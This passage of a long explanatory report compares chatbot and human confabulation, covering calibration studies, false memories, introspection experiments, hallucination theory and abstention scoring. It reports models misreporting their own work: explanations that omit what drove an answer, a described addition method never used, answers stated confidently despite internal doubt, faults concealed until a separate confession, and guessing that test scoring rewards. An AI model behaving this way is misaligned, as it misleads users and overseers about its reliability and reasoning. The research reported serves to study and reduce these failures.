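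They then showed each question, with the model's answer and explanation, to people who mostly knew little about the subject, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models' own probabilities had AUCs of 0.75 for both sets of exam questions and 0.78 for the trivia, while the readers' estimates had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60. Readers also tended to overestimate the accuracy of the exam answers. They therefore missed most of the useful information about errors that the models' probabilities contained.

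In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose and fell with the certainty these phrases expressed. Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the phrase matched the model's probability, such as an "I am not sure" on a low-probability answer. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved in those cases. The researchers selected the cases from ratings they had already collected, so they simulated a chatbot whose wording matches its probabilities rather than testing one. The readers' own choices on the exam questions didn't get more accurate. A warning that an answer is doubtful doesn't provide a better answer, so it is most useful to people who can check.

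The models are old, and the researchers chose questions that spread the models' confidence fairly evenly from low to high. If a chatbot is sure of nearly everything, its confidence is less useful to readers trying to spot its errors. The study also had no human speakers, so it didn't test whether people convey their doubts any better. Listeners may also judge confidence differently in people and chatbots. Cash and colleagues cite research by Colombatto and Fleming in which people credited an AI system with more confidence than another person who had given the same response.

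*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Sundar suggests that this happens because a reply to a person's specific question seems tailor-made. People may have learned to treat ease and attentiveness in a human speaker as signs of competence, but a chatbot writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. In the experiment, options for verifying the information helped restore some skepticism.

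### How prompts and training change the warning

Chatbots can warn a user by hedging or by declining to answer. The AA-Omniscience scores show how much current models differ in declining, but not how many of their wrong answers came with a hedge. In the test with impossible programming requests, about a third of the failures came with some warning.

Hedging also depends heavily on the instructions. One added sentence changed how much the small models tested by Kim and colleagues hedged. The researchers also found that methods for detecting hallucinations flagged expressed uncertainty more readily than confident errors. They warn that as models admit ignorance more often, the errors that remain will mostly be confident ones. David would make no errors if he left out every answer he doubted, but a real chatbot that did the same would still make the errors it was most confident in. Those errors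 would be harder to spot, even though the chatbot's users would be better off.

A model's stated confidence also depends on when it is asked for. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) describes a method of asking a model how confident it is about a question, then asking separately for the answer. This reduced overconfidence on two sets of exam questions and made the ratings vary more with difficulty, as people's do. Because such a rating comes before the answer, like a feeling of knowing, it can indicate that a question is hard but can't reflect errors in the particular answer that follows.

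According to *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, changing the rating scale changed the quality of the confidence ratings that models gave, including GPT-5.2's. Cash and colleagues used a scale from 50 to 100% for their quizzes, and Yoshizawa and colleagues used one from 0 to 100%, which may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies.

Training can make a model's confidence a worse warning of error. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4's answer probabilities became less well calibrated after training on human judgments of its answers. One possible reason is that the programs that score answers during such training tend to favor confident ones. The paper also reports that models mostly overstate their confidence when they have to put it into words, and that stated confidence and answer probabilities measure different things. The good AUCs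 that Steyvers and colleagues calculated from probabilities therefore don't show that the models would have done as well if asked how sure they were.

### Doubt about the question or about the answer

A chatbot's stated doubt may reflect how hard a question looks more than what that chatbot knows. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that one model's estimates of difficulty predicted another model's results about as well as they predicted its own. Such estimates will still help a user spot questions that most models would get wrong, such as the exact dimensions of an obscure painting, but they will miss gaps peculiar to one model and questions that are harder than they look. People take similar shortcuts, as the arithmetic experiment shows.

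Rankings of how well models' confidence predicts their errors are also shaky because automatic marking can be wrong. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, from March 2026, checked a marking program against 1,200 human verdicts. The program had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's because it missed right answers inside longer sentences. When a model is confident in a correct answer that gets marked wrong, it looks overconfident, and this affects wordy models most. With better marking, a model from the French company Mistral dropped from first to third of four on one measure of self-knowledge.

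### Whether chatbots give less warning than people

GPT-4 was clearly worse than people at signaling doubt on ordinary general knowledge. But by early 2025, the Claude models estimated their quiz scores more accurately than the average person did, while ChatGPT remained badly overconfident. None of the chatbots had an AUC above 0.65 on either quiz, so asking one for a confidence rating would have helped a user only a little.

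The case against chatbots is stronger when nobody asks how confident they are, because the wording of those answers left out most of what the models' probabilities could have revealed about likely errors. It is strongest for facts the speaker doesn't know, because people usually admit not knowing and many leading chatbots don't. People lose much of this advantage on half-known facts and old memories.

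The chatbots of late 2026 decline to answer at such different rates that the choice of chatbot probably matters more than the general difference between chatbots and people.

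## Whether people and models can tell from the inside that they are inventing

People who confabulate are by definition unaware of it, but brain scans can sometimes show a difference between true and false memories that feel the same. Researchers have also found signals inside language models that help predict wrong answers, including some that don't show in the wording of the answer. These signals suggest that a chatbot's internal activity can differ between an invention and a known fact. But models report on their internal states only some of the time and often get the details wrong. Healthy people make similar mistakes about the reasons for their own choices.

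Observers can sometimes detect a signal of invention that is of no use to the speaker. The signal is usable if it changes the answer, for example by making "I don't know" more likely. Awareness also requires the speaker to recognize the invention and be able to report it. None of the experiments described here tests whether chatbots have conscious experiences, so for chatbots "awareness" means only an accurate report that depends on the internal state.

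### True and false memories in the brain

Cabeza, Rao and colleagues (2001), in *Can medial temporal lobe regions distinguish true from false?*, used brain scans to study the false memories that lists of related words can create. Twelve students watched videos in which a man and a woman took turns reading such lists. The students then saw single words and judged whether each was old or new. They called 88% of the listed words old, along with 80% of closely related words that weren't on the lists and 12% of unrelated words.

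The hippocampus, a brain region essential for memory, was about equally active for the listed words and the related ones. A neighboring region, the left parahippocampal gyrus, was more active for the listed words, and it responded no more strongly to related words than to unrelated ones. Cabeza and colleagues concluded that the hippocampus recovers a word's meaning, while the gyrus recovers sights and sounds. A falsely remembered word fits the meaning of the list, but the students never heard anyone say it, so they have no voice or face to recover.

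Despite this difference, the students accepted four fifths of the related words. They took about 0.16 seconds longer over these than over the listed words, and Cabeza and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people rated their true memories as richer in sensory detail. Asking what the speaker sounded like may therefore reveal more than asking whether someone heard the word, but it isn't a reliable check. According to *True and False DRM Memories*, people will even name the voice that supposedly read them a word that wasn't on the list.

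The scans show averages over twelve people and many words, so they don't establish whether a scan could be used to judge a single memory. Earlier scans had found no difference in this part of the brain, and Cabeza and colleagues made the speakers' voices and faces prominent in the hope of finding one. Later research has been mixed. *Evidence of memory from brain data* reports considerable overlap between the brain networks involved in true and false memories, and *False memories in forensic psychology* calls the findings a patchwork, although several studies have linked sensory areas mostly to true memories.

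### Invented reasons for real choices

People asked how they remembered their mother's maiden name usually say that it just came to them, but they readily explain why they chose a job or like a friend. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people produce such explanations by looking for a plausible cause, not by observing their own thinking. The explanation is therefore right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

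This research included the 52 shoppers who praised identical stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had affected their choice, nearly all denied it.

In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later did a word-association task. Memorizing "ocean-moon," for example, was supposed to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, memorizing the pairs raised the frequency of such answers from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all the students could still recall them.

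But if the word pairs only doubled the frequency of such answers, about half of the students who gave one would have done so anyway, and "My mother uses Tide" may have been their true reason. The experiment shows that the group's explanations left something out, but it can't show which students were wrong. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the common view that the stocking study proves that introspection about decisions is untrustworthy.

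Patients with a "split brain" provide clearer cases, because the experimenter knows the real reason for a choice. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the halves of these patients' brains. Each half sees the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand (Gazzaniga, 1998). The left half usually does the talking. In an experiment Gazzaniga describes in MPR News' *The roots of consciousness* (2017), he showed a chicken claw to a patient's left half and a snow scene to the right half. The patient's right hand pointed to a picture of a chicken and the left hand to a shovel. Asked why, the patient said that the claw goes with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The talking half had not seen the snow, so it could not have known why the left hand had pointed to the shovel.

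Healthy people can do the same. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and at most 26% counting those who said afterward that they had noticed something. They did no better when the two faces looked very different.

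In most of the other cases, people explained a choice they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found them just as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some participants mentioned features that only the wrong face had. For example, someone who had picked a blond woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. Others mentioned features of the face they had originally picked, so people sometimes still gave their real reason. The same thing happens with food. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010), shoppers noticed no more than a third of swaps between jams or teas, and no more than half when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

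People in these experiments had good reason to trust that they were holding the photograph or jam they had chosen. Even so, they gave a false account of their choice when they could have said they didn't know why they had made it. Marcus's claim that healthy people rarely make things up is therefore much more convincing when people state facts about strangers than when they explain their own choices.

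### Signals of error inside a model

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models answer questions and then judge whether their answers were true. Large models tended to assign a higher probability to "true" when the answer was right. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer, but this worked less well on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

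Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, looked instead at whether a model gives the same answer each time. They asked each question several times and grouped answers with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. If pᵢ is the share of answers with meaning i, the semantic entropy is:

- H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

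If a model names the same town ten times, the entropy H is 0. If it names five towns twice each, H is log₂ 5, about 2.3 bits, which suggests it is guessing. The method can't detect when a model repeats the same wrong town every time, because the entropy is then 0, as it is for a well-known fact. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, while Kim and colleagues use it for questions that a model gets wrong no matter how they are worded.

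Neither method explains why a model answers a question when it doesn't know the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) offers a partial explanation. It traces "features", patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When someone asks about a person, features that make the model decline to answer are active by default. If the name is familiar, other features suppress them, and the model answers.

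For example, the model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it answers that it doesn't know. But when the researchers switched on the features for familiar names, it answered that Batkin plays chess.

The same error can happen without any interference when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named one he didn't write. Recognizing his name had apparently suppressed the "don't know" response, even though the model had no correct title. This would explain why the chatbots in HalluHard invented more about obscure artists than about fictitious ones. It also resembles the arithmetic experiment, in which familiar numbers gave people a false feeling of knowing.

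So this model had a usable signal, since the signal affected whether it answered. But the signal depended on whether the name was familiar, and a name can be familiar when the model doesn't have the answer. The explanation also comes from one small model, and Anthropic's tracing method gave a satisfying account of only a minority of the prompts the researchers tried.

Kim and colleagues tested how well such signals work in practice. They compared three kinds of detection method, based on doubt that the model put into words, disagreement between its repeated answers, or its internal states. Verbal signals were the worst at detecting confabulations, which contain no expression of doubt, and internal signals were the best.

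Most detectors work best on answers in which the model has already expressed doubt, where they are least needed. On average, seven uncertainty-based methods gave these answers their highest hallucination scores (0.61 out of 1, compared with 0.54 for confabulations). The methods missed 34% of the confabulations when the prompts only asked for an answer. When an added instruction allowed the model to say "I don't know", they missed half of the confabulations that remained.

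These results come from the same two small models as before, with only a few methods of each type. They also measure only how many wrong answers a method catches, which can be increased by flagging more answers, including correct ones. Still, they show that a model's internal states can signal that an answer may be wrong even when its words don't. A developer could use that signal to mark doubtful answers for the user, even if the chatbot couldn't report it.

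### Whether models can report their internal states

When a chatbot writes "I'm not sure about this", it may only be imitating people who write such sentences. To test whether models can report their actual internal states, researchers must already know what those states are. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this problem by planting a state in the model. Anthropic had introduced the research in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*.

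Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity just before it answered "Tell me about" a certain word, then subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern specific to that word. He told the model that he might plant a thought in it, added the pattern to its internal activity in some trials and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the planted concept, and then named it correctly. Otherwise the model could have worked out the concept by reading its own answer, for example by noticing that it was writing about oceans.

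Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings. None of the public Claude models reported a planted thought in 100 trials without one, though some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often did. The planted patterns didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

Most trials failed. In one, with "ocean" planted, Claude denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. Even in successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that Claude had detected something and named it correctly. He warns that the rest of its account of the experience may have been made up. He told VentureBeat that the experiments were "kind of on hard mode", because training had never prepared Claude for the task.

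Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with swapped photographs. He inserted the word "bread" into an answer by Opus 4.1 where it made no sense. In its next reply, the model called the word an accident. But when he also planted the pattern for "bread" in the model's earlier activity, it described the word as intentional. The model apparently checked the word against its earlier internal state, a kind of check most people failed to make with the faces. But an absurd word is much easier to spot than a swapped photograph, so this doesn't show that the model is better than people at such checks.

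In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models, using 821 concepts. The rates depended on where in the model they planted the pattern, so the table gives the lowest and highest. These rates exclude garbled or irrelevant answers.

| Model | Reported a planted thought | Also named it correctly | False alarms |
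|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, best settings (Lindsey) | Not given separately | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 4% to 54% | 1% to 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 4% to 32% | 1% to 13% | 0 of 50 |

Zero false alarms in 30 trials does not rule out a true rate of nearly 10%, since a model with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of making none.

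The more serious doubt is about what the models were detecting. At many settings, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received a planted thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it said in 29% of trials that it felt it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Planting a thought evidently makes the model more likely to say yes to strange questions. But at the better settings it reported its own planted thoughts more often than it agreed to any of these other claims, so it does seem to detect them to some extent.

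When the models named the wrong concept, their guesses showed little relation to the one the researchers had planted. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Qwen's other wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the planted concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people know they made a choice and invent a plausible reason for it.

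To test whether detecting a thought and naming it are one process, they replaced the "Ok" in the model's earlier reply with the planted word. If one process handled both, this hint should have helped them about equally. For Qwen, it raised correct naming by up to 18 percentage points and detection by up to 11, and naming gained more at every point where they planted the pattern.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) makes a stronger case that models have some access to the content. The Qwen model in that study usually denied that anyone had planted a concept, but its internal activity showed clear signs of detection that faded in the last stages before it produced a word. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection might work, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The model's choices among nine concepts also carried 1.05 bits of information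 about which one the researchers had planted, out of a possible log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. *Latent Introspection* argues that generic noise can't explain this. Lederman and Mahowald reply that planting a concept makes a model more likely to produce its name, so the model may name it without recognizing anything.

Training strongly affects these reports. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that detection depends largely on the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. The paper also describes an experiment by Rivera and Africa in which, after a little more training, a model detected up to 95.5% of planted patterns and named 71.2% of new concepts, with no false alarms. A model's failure to report a state therefore doesn't prove that it is unable to do so.

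In all of these experiments, researchers planted the thoughts. A model that can detect an out-of-place "ocean" may still not notice that it has made up a birthplace in the normal course of writing. A more direct test would be to ask the model after each factual answer whether it remembered or guessed, then compare its reply with both its internal signals and the answer key.

### Models' accounts of their own reasoning

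When models explain how they reached an answer, their mistakes look much more like those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. In a 2025 study, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do in school.

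The model was trained on many explanations of schoolbook addition, so the description was a likely continuation of the conversation. But it learned to add without learning to describe its own method. Most people couldn't say how their brain retrieves 6 + 9 = 15 either, but someone who writes down a carried 1 has carried it, whereas the model described steps it hadn't taken.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A, followed by a new question. The models became more likely to choose A, even when it was wrong, and almost never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. Like the people in the stocking study, they were influenced by position but gave more plausible-sounding reasons for their choices.

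Chatbots still have this problem to some extent when they write out their reasoning before answering. The written steps can improve the answer, and a user can check them for errors. But the model generates these steps too, and they may leave out whatever determined the answer.

### Admitting errors afterward

Users often get a chatbot to admit an error by asking whether it is sure. The model may have recognized the error, or it may only be responding to the user's doubt, since people who are asked this question often turn out to be wrong. Distinguishing the two would require challenging right and wrong answers equally. If a model retracts both at the same rate, it has no useful ability to tell which of its answers are wrong.

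OpenAI has tried training models to admit faults without being challenged. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), its researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to write a separate report after each answer on whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, so admitting a fault didn't lower the score for the answer. The model often admitted faults that its main answer had concealed.

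This should work best when the model has some record of its mistake, such as skipping a step the user asked for. It should help much less with an invented birthplace if nothing inside the model marks the town as a guess. The model could then honestly report that it had followed every instruction and still be wrong, as Henry was about his marriage.

### How far chatbots "don't know they are doing it"

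The claim is wrong about errors that disappear when someone invites the model to say "I don't know", and about answers that Claude Opus 5 stated confidently while unsure. Alexander's term "shameless guesses" fits these errors fairly well, because the model has a usable sign of doubt and answers anyway.

The claim is more accurate for subjects the model only partly knows. A familiar name can suppress the "don't know" response, and the model may have no other warning it can use. "Confabulation" is the better word for these errors, even if a detector could find traces of them inside the model.

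People also cannot tell from the inside that they are inventing when they have a false memory or explain a choice they never made, though they usually notice when nothing comes to mind.

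## Whether chatbots will reach human rates soon

Nothing in the theory of language models rules out error rates as low as people's. A chatbot can already avoid many false answers by saying "I don't know" more often, though it also loses some right answers. But when chatbots will match people depends on which human rate one picks and how fast one expects errors to fall. Reasonable choices give dates from late 2026 to 2034.

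### Why training produces false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that errors arise in the first stage of training because a model can't tell some false statements from true ones. They say the errors persist through later stages because most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in Nature in April 2026.

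Their mathematical argument compares writing true statements with the easier task of sorting true statements from false ones. Take a mixture that is half true statements from the training text and half random false ones. A language model can sort them if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. A model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

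- Error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid answers ÷ number of false answers) − δ

The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and the total probability of those statements in its training text. The first stage of training, which rewards accurate prediction of text, pushes δ toward zero.

Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday. Nothing in the text favors one date over another, so the model gives each a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the cutoff is 1/364. No date exceeds it, so the model sorts every date as false. This is wrong only for the true statements, which make up half the mixture, so the sorting error rate is 50%. With δ at zero, the formula gives a writing error rate of at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a date picked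 at random would be wrong.

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so models rarely misspell words. Other errors come from a poor model rather than missing information. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it gave 2 or 3 in ten trials. It processes text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out first and counts reliably. Better models can therefore eliminate errors of this kind, but reasoning cannot supply a birthday that is missing from a model's training data.

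### Facts that appear only once

In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) estimated how many such errors to expect for arbitrary facts that no rule can supply, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. They used a method that goes back to Alan Turing. By this method, if a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

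In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in a training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of that kind would be new. A model that imitates the text faithfully will state new birthdays about as often. It has to make them up, so nearly all of them will be false. This gives a lower bound:

- Hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

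"Calibration" here concerns how often a model writes a statement compared with how often that statement appears in real text, not whether the model's stated confidence is accurate.

The bound can't explain every invention. A published paper usually appears on many web pages, so references should rarely be one-off facts, yet early chatbots invented references in large numbers. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the models may have had too little capacity to store the real ones, in which case those inventions were avoidable.

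The bound also applies only to a model that has completed just the first stage of training and is answering from memory. Later training deliberately makes a model behave differently from its training text, for example by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that never hallucinates because it answers only from a calculator and a fixed list of questions with answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. A chatbot with web search can also avoid the bound by looking up facts that it saw once or never in training. But if the search fails, it must still choose between guessing and abstaining.

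Later work has tested and extended the bound. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship between one-off facts, miscalibration and hallucination varied a great deal with the model and the data, so they treat the bound as a guide to the direction of the effect. It can't be used to forecast a particular chatbot's error rate.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that giving up calibration isn't enough to stop a model from hallucinating. In their framework, hallucination depends on how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, and a model that produces such statements will almost certainly hallucinate, however much data it has. But the framework treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. This assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can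 work out a sum it has never seen. The result also concerns models that write without a prompt, so we can infer little from it about chatbots that can search or decline a question.

### Why guessing survives later training

Later training could teach models to abstain when they don't know, but developers also want high scores on well-known tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer with invented facts. Kalai and colleagues, like Alexander, compare models with students taking exams, but add that people learn outside school that bluffing can embarrass them.

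The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the examiner wants before a model answers. If p is the probability that an answer is right, answering earns on average:

- p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero when p × (1 − t) is greater than (1 − p) × t, which simplifies to p > t. If the examiner wants at least 75% confidence, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure then gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. One that is 70% sure loses 0.2 points, and one that is exactly 75% sure breaks even. (The 2025 version misprints this penalty as 2, which would lower the threshold to two thirds.)

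Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and several national exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty and that the main tests should adopt this kind of scoring. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a harsh one favors models that answer cautiously and a mild one favors models that answer more freely. If the test states the penalty, one model can do best in both cases by adjusting how often it answers.

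This explanation fits the drop in wrong answers from o4-mini to the small GPT-5 model, which came almost entirely from the newer model abstaining more often. It explains developers' behavior less well. Kalai and colleagues show that most tests reward guessing, but they did not train models under different scoring rules to see how much less the models would guess. Developers may also want chatbots to answer because users prefer answers, and new tests wouldn't change that preference.

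### What caution costs

A chatbot that declined every question would be useless, so the practical question is how many right answers a developer must give up to avoid a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues measured this on SimpleQA in February 2026 with a simple safeguard. Each model answered a question twice, gave its first answer if it judged that the two agreed, and otherwise abstained. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated by subtraction from the published scores.

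| Model | Right, normally | Wrong, normally | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The models avoided between two and four wrong answers for each right answer they lost. For GPT-5, this exchange is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. For Gemini 3 Pro, a wrong answer has to do about half as much harm. Most people looking up a drug dose would accept either exchange, but a quiz team wouldn't, and neither would a developer whose customers compare chatbots by accuracy.

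How many right answers a model loses by abstaining depends on how well it can tell them from its wrong ones. If it couldn't tell them apart at all, abstaining on half its answers would remove half of the right ones along with half of the wrong ones. Caution can also make a model decline easy questions. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), a small test on older models, found that an instruction to abstain reduced hallucinations to zero for GPT-4o and its smaller version, but both then declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

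Knowing less about a subject can make it easier for a chatbot to be cautious. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can simply say so, while a model that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. As chatbots learn more, they will have partial knowledge of more subjects, which is where both chatbots and people tend to confabulate.

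Kate Soule, who directs technical product management for IBM's Granite models, told IBM that developers need better ways to find a middle ground between always answering and always abstaining. Vempala, one of the researchers behind the scoring proposal, warned that rewarding "I don't know" during the first stage of training might damage a model's general performance, because nobody fully understands why that stage works so well.

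### Whether models can follow the scoring rule

A stated penalty helps only if models respond to it. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But when each wrong answer lost them 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Smaller models respond to the wording of the prompt but hardly at all to the threshold it sets. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, instructing them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstentions, but it reduced them by less than one percentage point.

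Training helped only partly. Moon trained one model, OLMo 3, with thresholds of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50%, but only 17% at a threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose. But when Moon added the harmless request "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered 93% of the questions at a threshold of 75%, up from 5%.

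Developers could instead have separate software compare the model's estimated chance of being right with the threshold. In Moon's tests, this gave reliable control over how many questions the model answered. But when Moon tuned the software on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another with more obscure subjects, the software let through so many wrong answers at a threshold of 75% that declining every question would have scored better. A developer would therefore need graded examples of the kinds of questions users ask.

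The results show that a model that often abstains on a test can stop abstaining when a user phrases a request differently. The models were small and the questions short, so leading chatbots may still be able to learn the rule.

### Earlier predictions

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was asked about invented recipes during a visit to Delhi in June 2023. He expected the problem to be in "a much, much better place" in a year and a half to two years, and thought people would no longer be talking about it (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will…*). That period ended between December 2024 and June 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI released o3, which gave twice as many wrong answers on PersonQA as the model before it. In September 2025, OpenAI still called hallucinations "a fundamental challenge for all large language models". Kalai and colleagues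 describe a substantial fall in hallucination rates since the early models, so Altman was right that models would improve, but people were still talking about the problem.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the startup Inflection AI, made a bolder prediction in June 2023. He wrote on Twitter that hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025. He was wrong, even allowing for the difficulty of the questions on AA-Omniscience. In November 2025, all but three of the models on it were more likely to answer wrongly than correctly.

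The pessimists have a mixed record too. The linguist Emily Bender told O'Brien in 2023 that the problem "isn't fixable", because language models only ever make things up and are right by chance. But chance poorly explains how a model such as Claude Fable 5.1 answers two thirds of a hard set of questions correctly from memory. Bender also predicted that the remaining errors would be more obscure and harder for readers to notice. HalluHard supports this prediction, since the models it tested often invented details about little-known works.

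Bill Gates wrote in July 2023 that models could learn to distinguish fact from fiction "over time", a forecast that no result could refute. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Commenting on the same research, Soule told IBM that "There are always going to be hallucinations" and that other software would have to catch them. Huang first said that a solution was several years away and later said that the problem was over. None of them named a year in which chatbots would match people.

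### How the date of parity depends on the assumptions

If a chatbot's error rate is C, the human rate is H, and the chatbot's rate halves every h years, the two will be equal after:

- h × log₂(C ÷ H) years

Claude Fable 5.1's failure-to-abstain share was 69% in November 2026. Healthy people had a share of about 5% when asked about invented names and at least 58% when asked how they had heard about the September 11 attacks. Nobody has measured people's share on AA-Omniscience, so the table also includes an assumed rate of 25%. Falling from 69% to 5% would take log₂(13.8), or about 3.8, halvings.

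| Human rate | Errors halve every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2028 | 2030 | 2034 |
| 25% (assumed) | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| 58% | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

The date varies by up to seven years depending on which human rate is used, and by up to six depending on how fast chatbots are assumed to improve. It depends just as much on which chatbot is considered. Gemini 4 Carbon's share was 11%, which is already below the two higher human rates. It would reach 5% in 2027 if its errors halved every six months or every year, and in 2029 if they halved every two years.

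The halving is only an assumption. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, the failure-to-abstain share of Anthropic's best models rose from 48% to 73% in ten months. If that trend continued, they would never reach human rates. Google, however, cut the share by tens of points between one model and the next, so progress may come in jumps that a smooth curve would not predict.

Chatbots could already have matched people if the error rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly. Suppose a volunteer knows the answers to 10% of the AA-Omniscience questions and bluffs on 5% of the rest. The volunteer then answers 4.5% of all questions wrongly, almost the same as Carbon, which gets 4.6% wrong and 59% right. If the volunteer bluffs on 25% of the rest, the human share rises to 22.5%, about the same as Fable 5.1's.

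### Why a better score may not mean fewer errors in use

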